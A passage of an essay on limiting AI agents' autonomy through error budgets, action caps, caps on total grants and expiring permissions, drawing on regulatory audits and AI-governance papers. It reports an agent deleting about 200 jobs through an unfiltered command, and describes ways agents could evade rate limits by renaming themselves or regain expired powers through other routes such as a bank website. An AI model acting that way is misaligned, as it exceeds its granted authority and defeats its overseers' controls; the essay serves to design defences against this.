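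The same limit applies to promotion based on verified cases. An agent that handles 1,000 verified incidents without error probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of similar incidents. This could be enough for restarting a stuck program, where a mistake does little harm, but not for an action that could take down a whole region. In addition to test results, Google therefore requires built-in limits in the tools that agents use, so that no single command can cause such an outage.

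The engineers who wrote for USENIX concluded that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, need "error budgets of zero". A team can't manage a budget of zero because the first failure exceeds it. The engineers propose looking for hazardous states, which are conditions that could lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances, and getting out of them before the loss occurs. The email company could count how often the assistant prepares a payment to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. Most of those payments would be legitimate, but they happen often enough to measure, and an increase would warn the company before anyone lost money.

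### What an AI company can borrow

Three parts of the model still apply despite these objections: a rule that people agree on in advance, a number that both sides accept, and a consequence that follows automatically. None of them requires errors and grants to be the same kind of thing.

People need to agree on the rule early, because once a launch is waiting, everyone knows who would lose from a strict one. McCoy and Forsgren recommend that product managers, developers and reliability engineers all approve the policy, and that they revise the target if any group is unwilling to enforce the policy. Ferguson, a Google engineer quoted in TechBeacon's *SRE in practice*, advises teams to decide beforehand what to do on reaching a limit and then do it. GitLab's wording and the two Google policies suggest that following through is harder than deciding.

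Suppose the email assistant makes 200,000 automatic payments every four weeks, and the payments team and the risk team agree that up to 100 may be wrong. If users start reporting ten wrong payments a day, the burn rate is 2.8 and the budget will be gone in ten days. Under the agreed rule, the company then stops granting the assistant new permissions and also requires users to approve every payment to a new supplier, because stopping new grants alone would not stop the faulty payments.

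The company has to be careful about when it lifts the restriction. Thurgood's policy ends the halt once the service is back within its target. If users are approving risky payments, fewer will go wrong, and the old errors will leave the window after four weeks even if nobody has fixed the assistant. Under that rule, the company would then return the permission to an assistant that is just as likely to make the same mistakes.

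Tipton and Bramley focus on root causes, and the company could likewise require an explanation of the wrong payments as well as a better number. It could also keep recording which payments the assistant would have made alone and compare them with what users decided. Google requires a similar feature in its agents' tools, so that people can see the likely result of an action before it happens. If the assistant would still have paid 300 false invoices in four weeks, the company has a clear reason to keep the approval step.

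## Limits on how much autonomy is granted

An error budget responds to failures, so a company that wants to limit permissions needs a different rule. Several such rules are called "autonomy budgets", but most of them don't limit the total permissions granted.

### Three kinds of budget

An action budget limits what an agent may do while it runs, such as how many files it may delete in an hour. A cap on new grants limits how many permissions a company may add in a period. A cap on grants in force limits the total that the system may do without approval at any given time, no matter when the company allowed it.

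The term "autonomy budget" causes confusion because it is used for different things. Harn, a programming language with built-in functions for running AI agents, has a feature by that name that is really an action budget. A developer sets how many times an hour or a day an agent may start work alone. Once the agent reaches the limit, the software blocks the next run and sends it to a human reviewer for approval. The counts reset hourly and daily, and each run counts once, however many actions the agent takes in it. Bhati uses the term for the money, risk and human attention that an organisation is willing to allow for one task.

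| Kind of limit | Example for the email assistant | When room returns | Effect on total expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action budget | At most $2,000 in payments per user per day | Every day | Limits damage from payments, but new grants can add other kinds of damage |
| Cap on new grants | Two launches a quarter | Every quarter | Slows growth without stopping it |
| Cap on grants in force | Expected losses of at most $150,000 a year from everything the assistant does | When the company withdraws a grant or makes the product safer | Stops growth at $150,000 |

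The email company made exactly two launches in each of its six quarters, so it would have complied with a cap of two per quarter, yet its expected losses could still have reached 3.1 times the original figure. They could keep growing after that, because the cap allows new launches every quarter. A cap of one launch a quarter would spread the same twelve launches over three years instead of eighteen months. Reviewers could learn more between launches, but the assistant would end up with the same permissions. A waiting period between frontier AI models has the same limitation.

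### How an agent deleted 200 workloads

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes action budgets in the systems that build and test Anthropic's code. In one incident, an AI agent was deleting computing jobs that it considered no longer useful. One step in selecting them produced an empty result, which left the deletion command without a filter, so it matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the jobs were long training jobs that may not have saved their progress.

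The agent broke no access rule, because it was using Malhotra's credentials, which allowed deletion. Removing that permission would have prevented the accident, but a person would then have had to do every legitimate deletion for the agent.

A neighbouring team compromised by capping deletions at a fixed number per hour. The cap applies separately to each type of resource and each namespace, which is a section of the computing system set aside for particular work. An agent can make deletions without approval up to the cap, and the software rejects any beyond it. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session, so the agent has to ask a person to run the command.

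The allowance refills every hour because routine cleanup never ends. A fixed lifetime allowance would eventually run out, and engineers would have to keep requesting more. To avoid the paperwork, they might well request one too large to be a useful limit. An hourly allowance lets a working agent continue the next hour and gives people time to notice a faulty one. At the speed of the incident, a cap of 30 deletions an hour would have stopped the agent after about 14 seconds.

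Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the cleanup after a few tens of workloads, but that depends on what the limit counts. If the workloads had been spread across 20 namespaces, ten in each, a cap of ten deletions an hour per namespace would have allowed them all. A company that sets limits for separate areas therefore also needs an overall limit. A refilling limit also does little to stop slow mistakes, since 30 deletions an hour adds up to 720 a day.

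For that reason, Malhotra's team also watches totals. One of its agents opens an investigation whenever a test job fails. One morning, an engineer noticed that the number of investigations had risen far above normal. Each investigation looked reasonable, but dozens of the failures came from a single infrastructure fault. The team told the agent to look for a shared cause first, and it opened fewer redundant investigations. Malhotra says that written instructions like this work about 80% of the time, so the team enforces hard limits with separate software.

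That software has to identify which agent is acting. If an agent could supply its own name, it could use up its allowance as "Sachin" and get a new one as "Sachin two". In Malhotra's setup, every request passes through a proxy, a separate program that holds the real credentials and attaches an identity the agent can't change. Any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity, so dividing the work among them doesn't create new allowances.

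The same problem can arise even when no one is trying to evade the limit. By default, Harn keeps a separate count for each session, so according to its documentation, the count never accumulates if every run starts a new session. The email company should count payments by customer account, so that restarting the assistant doesn't restore its daily allowance.

### Refilling a privacy budget

An allowance that refills every hour suits deletions because people can repair much of the damage before the next refill. It works badly when effects accumulate, as they do in differential privacy, a method of collecting statistics about many people while limiting what anyone can learn about any one of them.

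In one version, a person's device adds random noise to each piece of data before sending it. Suppose an app asks whether you have an illness, and your phone sometimes replaces the true answer with a random one. A single answer proves little about you, but if the phone answers the same question a hundred times with fresh noise, the true answer will be clear from how often it appears.

Researchers measure this risk as a privacy loss, written ε (epsilon). A loss of ε can multiply the risk to someone's privacy by up to e^ε, where e is about 2.718. A loss of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and a loss of 2 allows 7.4. When a person sends several pieces of data, the total loss is at most the sum of the separate losses:

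total ε ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, analysed the code and behaviour of Apple's system for Macs. Each item a computer sent had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2, within the range researchers usually consider. But the settings allowed several items a day, so the daily total could reach 16, made up of 4 for two new words, 10 for ten links into apps, and 1 each for an emoji and a search item.

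Apple's system then renewed the allowance of 16 every day, so the permitted loss reached 480 after 30 days. Tang and colleagues found that the total for a device might have no limit. A loss of 16 allows the risk to grow by a factor of almost nine million, so the mathematical guarantee was already very weak after one day. These figures don't measure what anyone learned about a user. Apple said that it attached no identifiers to the data and periodically deleted it, which may have made the real risk much smaller.

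The email company's allowances add up in the same way. A 10% increase is 0.095 on the logarithmic scale that ε uses, because e^0.095 is about 1.1. Twelve launches add up to 1.14, which allows losses of about 3.1 times the original level, because e^1.14 is about 3.1. A ceiling 50% above the original losses allows a total of 0.405, which is enough for four launches but not five. If the company renews the allowance every quarter, the total has no limit, as in Apple's system.

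But the company can withdraw a grant of autonomy, while nobody can reliably take back information that a data collector has learned. So a cap on autonomy doesn't have to be a lifetime allowance. The company can make room for a new grant by ending an old one.

### "One in, two out" rules for regulation

Governments have used exchanges like this to limit the cost of regulation to businesses. From 2011, Britain's "one in, one out" rule required a department that introduced a costly regulation to make equal savings elsewhere. The required savings rose to twice the cost in 2013 and three times the cost in 2016. Canada and the United States have had similar rules.

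According to the National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026), Britain has had at least ten national initiatives to reduce the cost of regulation since 2005, and the responsible departments never formally evaluated the earlier ones. The government estimated that it saved businesses £10 billion between 2010 and 2015. More than 90% of that came from ten changes, so the savings depended far more on a few large changes than on the number of regulations removed.

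In 2015 the government set a target of another £10 billion in savings by 2020. The National Audit Office's *The Business Impact Target* (2016) found that measures within the target had saved £0.9 billion, while measures outside it had added £8.3 billion in costs. About half of those costs came from a higher minimum wage, which ministers excluded because they had also cut business taxes. The auditors called the target's scope "open to manipulation". They also pointed out that the government didn't know how much existing regulations cost, so it couldn't know how ambitious its target was.

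The target later changed to keeping costs steady, but new regulations between December 2019 and August 2023 added £17 billion a year. The government abandoned the target in 2023.

Canada's rule requires departments to offset new paperwork costs dollar for dollar and to repeal one regulation for each new one that adds paperwork. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the internal review of the Red Tape Reduction Act* covers the results from 2012 to 2021. Departments removed $83.6 million in yearly paperwork costs and added $23.1 million. They also repealed 248 regulations and introduced 63 that counted under the rule, but 87% of the repealed regulations had no effect on businesses' paperwork. The second requirement removed old regulations but did little to reduce the burden.

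The government's own review concluded that the rule was working, but 58% of new regulations that added paperwork were exempt from the rule. Most of the exempt regulations had low costs, yet some businesses said their paperwork had increased overall.

In 2017 a US order required agencies to remove two regulations for each new one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined five of these agencies. According to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), official figures showed about nine removals for each new regulation, but they included removals of any size and only significant new regulations. When GAO counted only significant actions on both sides, the ratio was 1.9 to 1. Officials also said eight of nine sampled removals would probably have happened without the order. Some reported removals were proposals withdrawn before they took effect.

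A 2025 order raised the requirement to ten removals for each new regulation. *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*, from the White House office that oversees regulation (OIRA), reports 129 removals for each new regulation and savings of $211.8 billion. OIRA again counted small removals but only significant new regulations. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* explains that this encourages agencies to remove small burdens too, and that significant regulations impose most of the costs. The incentive is reasonable, but counting this way makes the ratio a poor measure of the overall burden.

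The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 428 of the 646 reported removals were guidance documents, letters and internal materials. Many of the others were regulations for programmes that had already ended. The Treasury claimed 61% of the savings, mostly by declaring tax documents obsolete. Some of these documents concerned laws that Congress had repealed years earlier.

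The same analysis found that new regulation slowed, with agencies issuing 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024. Part of that fall reflects the usual rush of rules at the end of a presidency, but 43 was below the first-year totals under Biden (70) and Obama (54). It was above the 23 issued in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, so a stricter exchange rule did not by itself mean fewer new rules.

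These audits provide little evidence that exchange rules greatly reduced total burdens. They show how an organisation can comply with a cap by leaving costs out, counting the two sides of an exchange differently or giving up things that no longer matter.

### A cap on the email assistant's total autonomy

The email company could try to avoid these problems, though the evidence for any such design comes from governments, not AI products. Suppose that after its fourth launch, when expected losses are about $146,000 a year, it caps them at $150,000.

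Someone who is responsible for losses but has no feature waiting for approval, such as the head of risk, should hold the budget. That person keeps a list of all grants in force, with the limits on each and a current estimate of its expected losses. These estimates can be unreliable, as the banks' risk models showed, so one independent team should make them all. The list should also cover permissions that users give by clicking "don't ask again" and any increase in an existing grant's limits. Otherwise a team could raise the assistant's payment limit from $500 to $5,000 without using any of the budget.

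Only the chief executive should be able to raise the ceiling, and should have to give a reason in writing. The record should make increases easy to see, because an organisation can comply with a limit by getting a larger one. The US Department of Homeland Security's actions added an estimated $37 billion in costs, but it still complied with the 2017 order because the White House budget office had given it a larger allowance.

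**Trading.** The fifth launch (routine replies to outside contacts) would raise expected losses to $161,051. The team behind it could ask another team to give up automatic archiving of newsletters, which added $11,000 when it launched. Subtracting that figure leaves $150,051, $51 over the ceiling. But if each grant adds 10% to the losses from everything else, the new total would be $146,410. The company can't settle this by adding and subtracting old estimates, so it should test the assistant with the exact set of grants it would have after the trade.

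The test also prevents teams from making room for new permissions by giving up ones that nobody uses. If users have stopped receiving newsletters, withdrawing the permission to archive them will barely reduce losses, so it will free little room. Under a cap of four grants, a team could exchange that unused permission for the power to pay new suppliers.

A team needs a reason to give up a grant. If all the room it frees goes to other teams, it will probably keep permissions it barely needs, but if it can save that room forever, it may block better uses. The company could let the team reserve the room for two quarters before opening it to everyone. Team allowances must also add up to no more than the company's ceiling, because otherwise every team could stay within its allowance while the company exceeds its limit on losses. British departments' savings targets, by contrast, totalled £15.8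 billion towards a goal of £10 billion, which allowed for some departments to fall short.

The old grant should end before the new one starts. Canadian departments have 24 months to offset a new cost and can count earlier reductions toward it. A similar delay for the email company would let losses stay above the ceiling for two years.

**Emergencies.** The ten-for-one order directs officials to write rules for emergency waivers and for savings that come from a different year or agency (Federal Register, 2025). The email company may also need exceptions. During a wave of scams, for example, it might want the assistant to quarantine suspicious messages immediately, even though the assistant will sometimes hide a genuine one.

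The budget holder could allow an emergency grant above the limit for 14 days if a senior manager outside the product team agrees. The grant's expected losses would still count towards the total, so everyone could see how far the company was over the limit. A competitor's launch shouldn't qualify as an emergency. Switching off a dangerous permission shouldn't require room in the budget.

An exception that isn't narrowly defined can end up being used for most exemptions. In Canada, 56% of exemptions came under a category that covered emergencies and other "unique or exceptional" circumstances. Some of these were responses to COVID-19, but the category was broad enough to include much else.

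### Objections to caps

A ceiling of $150,000 has no scientific basis. Computer scientists have the same difficulty with privacy budgets and, as Tang and colleagues note, usually treat the choice of ε as a social one. The mathematics shows how losses add up but not how much loss people should accept. The email company can make its choice less arbitrary by measuring current losses first. The British government, by contrast, set its 2015 target without knowing how much existing regulations cost. The company can also adjust a ceiling that proves too strict or too loose, as long as it records the change. A cap that never blocks anything may still be useful if teams design safer features because of it, but managers should check that this is happening.

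Caps can also block grants of autonomy whose benefits would outweigh the losses. New energy-efficiency rules for British homes would cost businesses an estimated £4 billion over ten years and bring social benefits of £4.5 billion over 70 years, but the government's target counted only the effect on businesses. Similarly, automatic bill payment might save the email company's users $2 million worth of time a year while adding $20,000 in expected losses. Managers should probably raise the ceiling for such a feature if they can't make room for it under the current one. But if they raise the ceiling for every popular feature, losses will grow much as they did without a cap.

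The way a company counts grants determines whether teams gain by bundling them. Canadian regulators warned that a limit on the number of regulations could encourage long, broad ones. A cap of two launches a quarter similarly encourages the email company's teams to put five permissions into one launch. Measuring the losses from the whole package removes that advantage. If small launches were exempt, teams might split launches instead, because ten launches that each add $900 in losses would all fall below a $1,000 threshold. The company can prevent this by testing small grants together every month and counting their combined losses.

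Teams could also manipulate the estimates, for example by asking for a new measurement only when they expect a lower figure. British officials said they did not update their estimates as new evidence arrived because they feared that departments would choose the updates that helped them meet their budgets. But without updates, departments never had to correct estimates that turned out wrong. The email company could re-estimate every grant on the same day during a full review, so that no team could choose only the favourable changes.

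Some teams may use up whatever a cap allows. A quarterly cap encourages this because unused launches expire at the end of the quarter, so a team with one good feature may add a weak one to fill its allowance. Unused room under a cap on the total doesn't expire, but teams may still rush to claim it before others do. The company should therefore require evidence that every grant benefits users, even when expected losses are well below the ceiling.

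## Grants that expire unless they are renewed

A cap on total autonomy makes a company end old grants only when it needs room under the cap for new ones. Under a sunset clause, old grants come up for a decision on a set date even if the company doesn't need the room, and they lapse unless someone renews them. Lawmakers have used such clauses since before American independence, and most of the evidence about them comes from legislation.

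### Four choices in a sunset clause

Anyone who writes a sunset clause has to settle four things:

- **The date.** A grant could last three months or three years, and risky grants should usually get less time.
- **Who must act.** The clause names the person who can renew the grant and the people who have to ask.
- **The evidence.** Renewal might require a new test, a record of incidents or only a signature.
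- **What happens on lapse.** The assistant might stop doing the task, or go back to asking its user first.

For example, the email company could let its assistant pay new suppliers automatically for one year. To renew this permission, the payments team has to show in a new test that these payments cause less than $30,000 a year in expected losses, and the head of risk has to agree. If that doesn't happen before the year ends, the assistant still prepares the payments, but users approve each one.

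A sunset clause ends the permission if the payments team forgets to review it or can't agree, whereas a rule that the team will "review the permission every year" lets it continue.

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, distinguish standard sunsets, which take effect on a fixed date, from conditional ones, which depend on an evaluation of the law. The email company's conditional clause might end the permission to pay suppliers if evaluators find too many false payments. It would also have to cover the case where nobody does the evaluation, or a team could keep the permission by delaying it.

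### The burden of proof

Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens when legislators do nothing. This matters because passing or repealing a law takes a lot of effort.

Suppose the email company's tests of automatic bill payment are inconclusive, and the losses could be anywhere from $5,000 to $40,000 a year. If the grant is permanent, its critics have to show that it is harmful enough to withdraw, so it stays in place. An expiry date moves the burden of proof to the payments team, which may not be able to show from the same tests that the grant is worth keeping.

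Expiry also changes what happens when someone blocks a decision. According to Gersen, Elbridge Gerry argued in the first US Congress that a tax law without an end date would allow the president or a single house to prevent its repeal. Similarly, if the email company requires the heads of product and risk to agree on any change to a grant, either of them can keep a permanent grant in place by refusing to withdraw it, but can end an expiring one by refusing to renew it.

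Alexander Hamilton made a related argument for the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Congress would have to debate the army and vote on it openly at least every two years, which would give opponents a regular chance to warn the public. Gersen considers this plausible but not certain. A later legislature might repeal a harmful law even without an expiry date, and temporary laws might be easier to pass or get less scrutiny at renewal.

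### One-year grants for the email assistant

If every grant lasts one year, the two from the first quarter expire at the start of the fifth, and the two from the second quarter expire at the start of the sixth. Four of the twelve launches therefore come up for renewal within the six quarters. If the company renews them all, expected losses still reach 3.1 times the original figure. If two lapse, they reach about 2.6 times the original (1.1^10), or $259,000 a year. If all four lapse, they reach about 2.1 times the original.

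The first four grants to come up for renewal are among the mildest, covering acknowledgements, newsletters, routine replies to colleagues and meeting invitations. The permission to pay new suppliers, granted in the sixth quarter, wouldn't expire until the start of the tenth. A company that cares most about payments could have payment permissions expire after three months and the newsletter permission after two years.

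In the long run, the effect depends on how often the company renews. If it keeps making eight one-year grants a year and renews a share s of those that expire, the number in force eventually settles at:

grants in force = 8 ÷ (1 − s)

If the company renews no grants, eight remain in force and losses settle at about 2.1 times their original level. If it renews half, 16 remain in force and losses settle at about 4.6 times the original level. If it renews 90%, 80 remain in force, which is hardly a limit, and if it renews all of them, the number grows forever.

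Renewal can also become another form of incremental approval. With twelve grants in force, ending any one would reduce expected losses by only about 9%, which may seem too little to justify annoying users. Each renewal request should therefore show the total expected losses estimated in the latest full review beside the figure for that grant.

### What happened to state sunset laws

In 1976 Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in the United States, and other states followed. Most of the early laws applied to government agencies, which would close unless legislators renewed them. Supporters hoped regular reviews would end wasteful programmes. By the 1990s enthusiasm had faded, and several states repealed their laws or switched to performance audits, which examine an agency without the threat of closure.

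Jones and Quandt returned to the question in *An iridescent sunset* (2025), using roughly 60 years of data on US states. According to Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, real GDP per person was on average about 27% (roughly $9,000) higher within ten years in states that adopted sunset provisions.

That is hard to believe as the effect of a review procedure. It would take about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year for ten years, which is more than the US economy's usual growth per person. The average became meaningfully smaller when Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of adopting states had small or negative estimates. A few states seem to account for much of the result, and their growth may have had another cause.

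The timing of the gains may be more useful to an AI company than their size. They tapered off about five years after adoption. Quandt suggests that the first reviews cleared a backlog of low-value agencies, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive a review and the process became routine. Four states also put expiry dates on regulations themselves. Tennessee gained an estimated $3,000 or so per person, but four states are too few to generalize from.

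An AI company's first round of renewals could similarly remove permissions that everyone had forgotten, and later rounds might remove very little. That would be fine if only useful grants were left, but it would also happen if reviewers had stopped paying attention. Quandt recommends active votes, no automatic extensions, and reviews in staggered waves so that each can be intensive.

### Whether expiry dates make approval easier

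A reviewer who doubts that the assistant should pay new suppliers might still agree to try it for a year. Underhill and Ayres tested whether people are similarly more open to laws that expire. They randomly assigned 1,639 US adults to read about a law on drug overdoses or on the health of people with Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant and a fixed sunset, a conditional sunset or no sunset.

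Sunset clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromised. The clauses also made liberals more confident that a future Congress would change a conservative law if it didn't work.

The participants were members of the public, and none of them was approving a product. The experiment suggests that some opponents drop their objections because they trust a later decision, but it gives no reason to think that an expiry date wins over reviewers in general. Trusting a later decision is a problem if the later reviewers renew the grant mainly because earlier ones approved it.

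Expiry dates can also make a measure look cheaper. Underhill and Ayres describe the US tax cuts of 2017, many of which were due to end after five or eight years. The law's projected cost over ten years was $1.5 trillion, but without the end dates it would have been $2.2 trillion. Critics said the $1.5 trillion figure understated the real cost because Congress would probably extend the cuts. In 2025, Congress made most of the expiring cuts for individuals permanent.

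The email company could make the same mistake by counting only one year of losses for a one-year grant. If the twelfth launch adds $28,500 a year in losses and the company renews 90% of its grants each time, reviewers should expect the launch to add about $77,000 in losses over three years ($28,500 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)). They should use the company's real renewal rate.

Some temporary measures do end. A 1994 US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed after ten years despite proposals to make it permanent. The counter-terrorism powers in the USA PATRIOT Act were mostly renewed. According to Gersen, Congress extended them for three months in late 2005, then renewed most of them in March 2006 after an intense debate.

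### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expired in June 2026, but the surveillance it had authorized continued. The law allowed intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and members of both parties have tried for years to require a warrant to search those messages.

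Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it for two years in 2024. Congress then postponed the April 2026 deadline twice. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction* reports that another extension failed in June. Many Democrats opposed it because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, who had no national security experience, to temporarily oversee the intelligence agencies. Nineteen House Republicans also voted against it.

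The power ended on June 12. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the law's transition rule, any order, authorization or directive already in effect continues until its own expiry date. The surveillance court approved the programme for another year in March, according to lawmakers and congressional aides, so the agencies can keep collecting until March 17, 2027, about nine months after the law expired.

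Before the lapse, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned of "a serious calamity", while Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called it a myth that the programme would "go dark". The transition rule also preserved communications companies' protection from liability and the court's power to compel them to cooperate, which some lawmakers had feared they would stop doing. In 2008, the court ordered Yahoo to obey a directive issued under an earlier surveillance law that had since expired.

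Congress still hadn't renewed the power by November 20, when *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported that collection was continuing under the existing court orders. If those orders expire without a new law, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target.

The transition rule was deliberate, and it prevented a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also weakened the deadline. The House left for a week's recess as the power expired, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CBS News that members wouldn't have gone home if they had seen a real threat.

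An AI company has to make sure the assistant actually loses its permission when a grant expires. If a grant lasts time T and credentials issued under it can last a further time d, the assistant could keep acting until T + d. The email company's records might show that supplier payments ended on June 30, while an access key issued on June 29 still works the following spring. The company should make every key expire no later than the grant that allows it. The same limit should apply to payments that users have already scheduled and to "don't ask again" settings.

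The holder of an expired permission can also find another way to do the same thing. Six days before Section 702 expired, the chairs of two Senate committees urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. The email assistant might lose its payment tool but still be able to pay an invoice by logging in to a bank's website. The company can check for this the day after the grant ends by asking the assistant to make a test payment by any means it can find.

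### Access reviews and unused permissions

Many organisations do periodic access reviews, in which managers confirm that employees still need their access to files and systems. A manager with ten employees who have 40 permissions each faces 400 decisions but can approve the whole list in a moment, which security staff call rubber-stamping. An access review works as a sunset clause only if access ends when the manager doesn't answer.

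People treat AI agents' requests in much the same way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About 34% said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

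About 77% of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. About 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. These answers are self-reported by people recruited mainly through professional contacts and social media, so they may reflect what respondents intend to do better than what they actually do.

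Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to renewal. If a user has approved 500 payments, the payments team might present that as evidence that the user wants automatic payment, but the user may have stopped reading after the first fifty. The team should have to provide evidence that doesn't depend on clicks, such as the share of false invoices in a sample that someone has checked.

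A yearly message asking users to renew all their permissions would have the same weakness. The company could instead ask about only the two or three riskiest permissions and show what the assistant had done with each, such as "paid 14 new suppliers, $6,200 in total". The others could expire unless the user had relied on them recently.

Google's Android phone system already does something similar. Since 2020, it has withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as access to location or the microphone, from many apps that the phone's owner hasn't opened for a few months. This avoids rubber-stamping because nobody has to review a list. An owner who opens the app again can grant the permission again.

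Expiry after disuse would suit permissions that a user granted once and forgot. Suppose 400,000 of the email assistant's million users have switched on payments to new suppliers, but only 100,000 have used them in the past three months. If the permission resets after three months without use, an attacker who hides payment instructions in an email can reach 100,000 people instead of 400,000. Ordinary mistakes would hardly decrease, because they come from permissions that people use. The company should count only payments that the user requested as use, or a scammer's payment would restart the three months.

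### Separating standing and short-lived authority

An agent that works on a schedule may run for months without its owner present. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system called AgentBound that splits such an agent's authority into two parts. The owner signs a standing delegation, which specifies the agent, the most it may do, how often it may run and a fixed end date. The agent can't act on this delegation alone. At the start of each run, the software uses the standing delegation to issue a task delegation, which covers only that run and soon expires.

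Each task delegation refers to the latest version of the owner's rules. Suppose the email assistant pays recurring bills every Monday under a one-year standing delegation, and each task delegation lasts 15 minutes. If the user lowers the payment limit from $500 to $200 on Wednesday, the new limit applies the following Monday. If the standing delegation ends on a Sunday, the assistant gets no authority on Monday. A run that began just before the standing delegation ended could continue for at most 15 minutes, compared with nine months for Section 702.

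Before each action, AgentBound also checks the delegation, the owner's rules and the receiving website's description of the action, including whether it is reversible. It then applies the strictest of the three results. In one example, a delegation permits an agent to launch an advertising campaign, but the owner's rules call for a review, so the agent has to wait for a person's approval. Renewing the delegation would not override that rule.

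The system keeps a signed record of every decision and of the versions of the rules behind it. At renewal, the email company could use such records to see how often the assistant had used a permission and how often the rules had stopped it.

Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results. AgentBound works only if the agent can't reach outside systems without passing through it, and it doesn't try to prevent attackers from planting instructions in what the agent reads. The software would also create 52 task delegations a year for the Monday payments without anyone having to reconsider the agent's authority. A person has to reconsider it only when the standing delegation ends, so the length of that delegation matters most.

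### Authority that follows current evidence

A fixed end date is a guess about when the evidence for a grant will be out of date. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes adjusting an agent's authority whenever the evidence changes. The owner sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Within that limit, the software determines what the agent may do now, using evidence that is valid and applies to present conditions.

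Valid evidence can stop applying when a system changes. Suppose the email company tested supplier payments thoroughly and then replaced the AI model behind the assistant. The test results would describe only the old assistant. Under Shajari's approach, the company could require approval for payments until it had tested the new model. A one-year grant would let the new model pay suppliers until it expired, which might be ten months away.

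Changes outside the agent can also reduce its authority. In Shajari's main example, testers evaluated a trading agent under certain assumptions about how much prices move. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the software can reduce the agent's trading limits, require human approval or limit the agent to making recommendations. The agent can regain its authority, up to the ceiling, when suitable evidence is available again.

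Actions that are already waiting to run need special care. Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a version number, called an epoch. If the agent gets permission for a trade in epoch 41 and the agent's limit shrinks before the trade goes out, the epoch becomes 42 and the software at the final step rejects the trade, which needs a new authorization. The email assistant would need the same check if it scheduled a payment on Monday for Friday and lost the permission on Wednesday.

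Shajari tested these mechanisms in prepared scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests checked whether the software reduced and restored authority correctly and rejected outdated actions. They did not measure whether it prevents harm, and they provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

Calendar expiry is cruder than continuous authorization, but it doesn't require anyone to notice that something has changed. For continuous authorization, people have to specify in advance which changes affect which evidence, and the software has to detect those changes. If scammers invent a new kind of false invoice that no monitor looks for, the assistant keeps its authority. With an expiry date, a person at least has to review the grant before it can be renewed. Continuous authorization also doesn't test whether the permission is still worth having, so a feature that hardly anyone needs can keep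 its permission as long as the evidence of safety is good.

The email company could use both an end date and conditions. The assistant could pay suppliers only if the grant hadn't expired and the tests still applied to the current model and conditions. A failed condition would suspend the permission immediately. The end date would apply to the ceiling, so managers would have to approve the ceiling again even after a year without alarms.

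### Keeping deadlines meaningful

Reviewers will renew almost everything if renewing a grant takes no effort and refusing it starts an argument. The company can reduce this imbalance by requiring the team that wants the grant to write a short case for it, and by preventing anyone from renewing several grants with one click. Some grants deserve more effort than others. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on newsletters and two days on supplier payments, and examine one randomly chosen minor grant in depth at each review.

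The company should also publish its renewal rate internally. A rate of 100% for two years would be a good reason to have someone else repeat a few of the reviewers' decisions, though it wouldn't prove that the reviewers were careless.

A lapse can also hurt users who did nothing wrong. If permission to pay recurring bills ends overnight and the assistant stops paying, some people will find out only when their electricity supplier contacts them about a missed payment. It is safer for the assistant to go back to asking for approval before each payment. With 200,000 automatic payments every four weeks, people would then have to decide on about 7,100 a day. If the assistant sends all the requests at once, many users will approve them without reading, so the company should warn users a month ahead and end the grant for different groups on different days. Even then, managers may find it hard to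 let a grant lapse once people depend on it.

Managers who fear disruption will be tempted to extend the deadline. Congress used short extensions for both the PATRIOT Act and Section 702. One extension can give reviewers time to finish a test, but repeated extensions make a temporary grant permanent without a proper review. The email company could allow a single 30-day extension, after which the AI would need approval again even if the review is unfinished.

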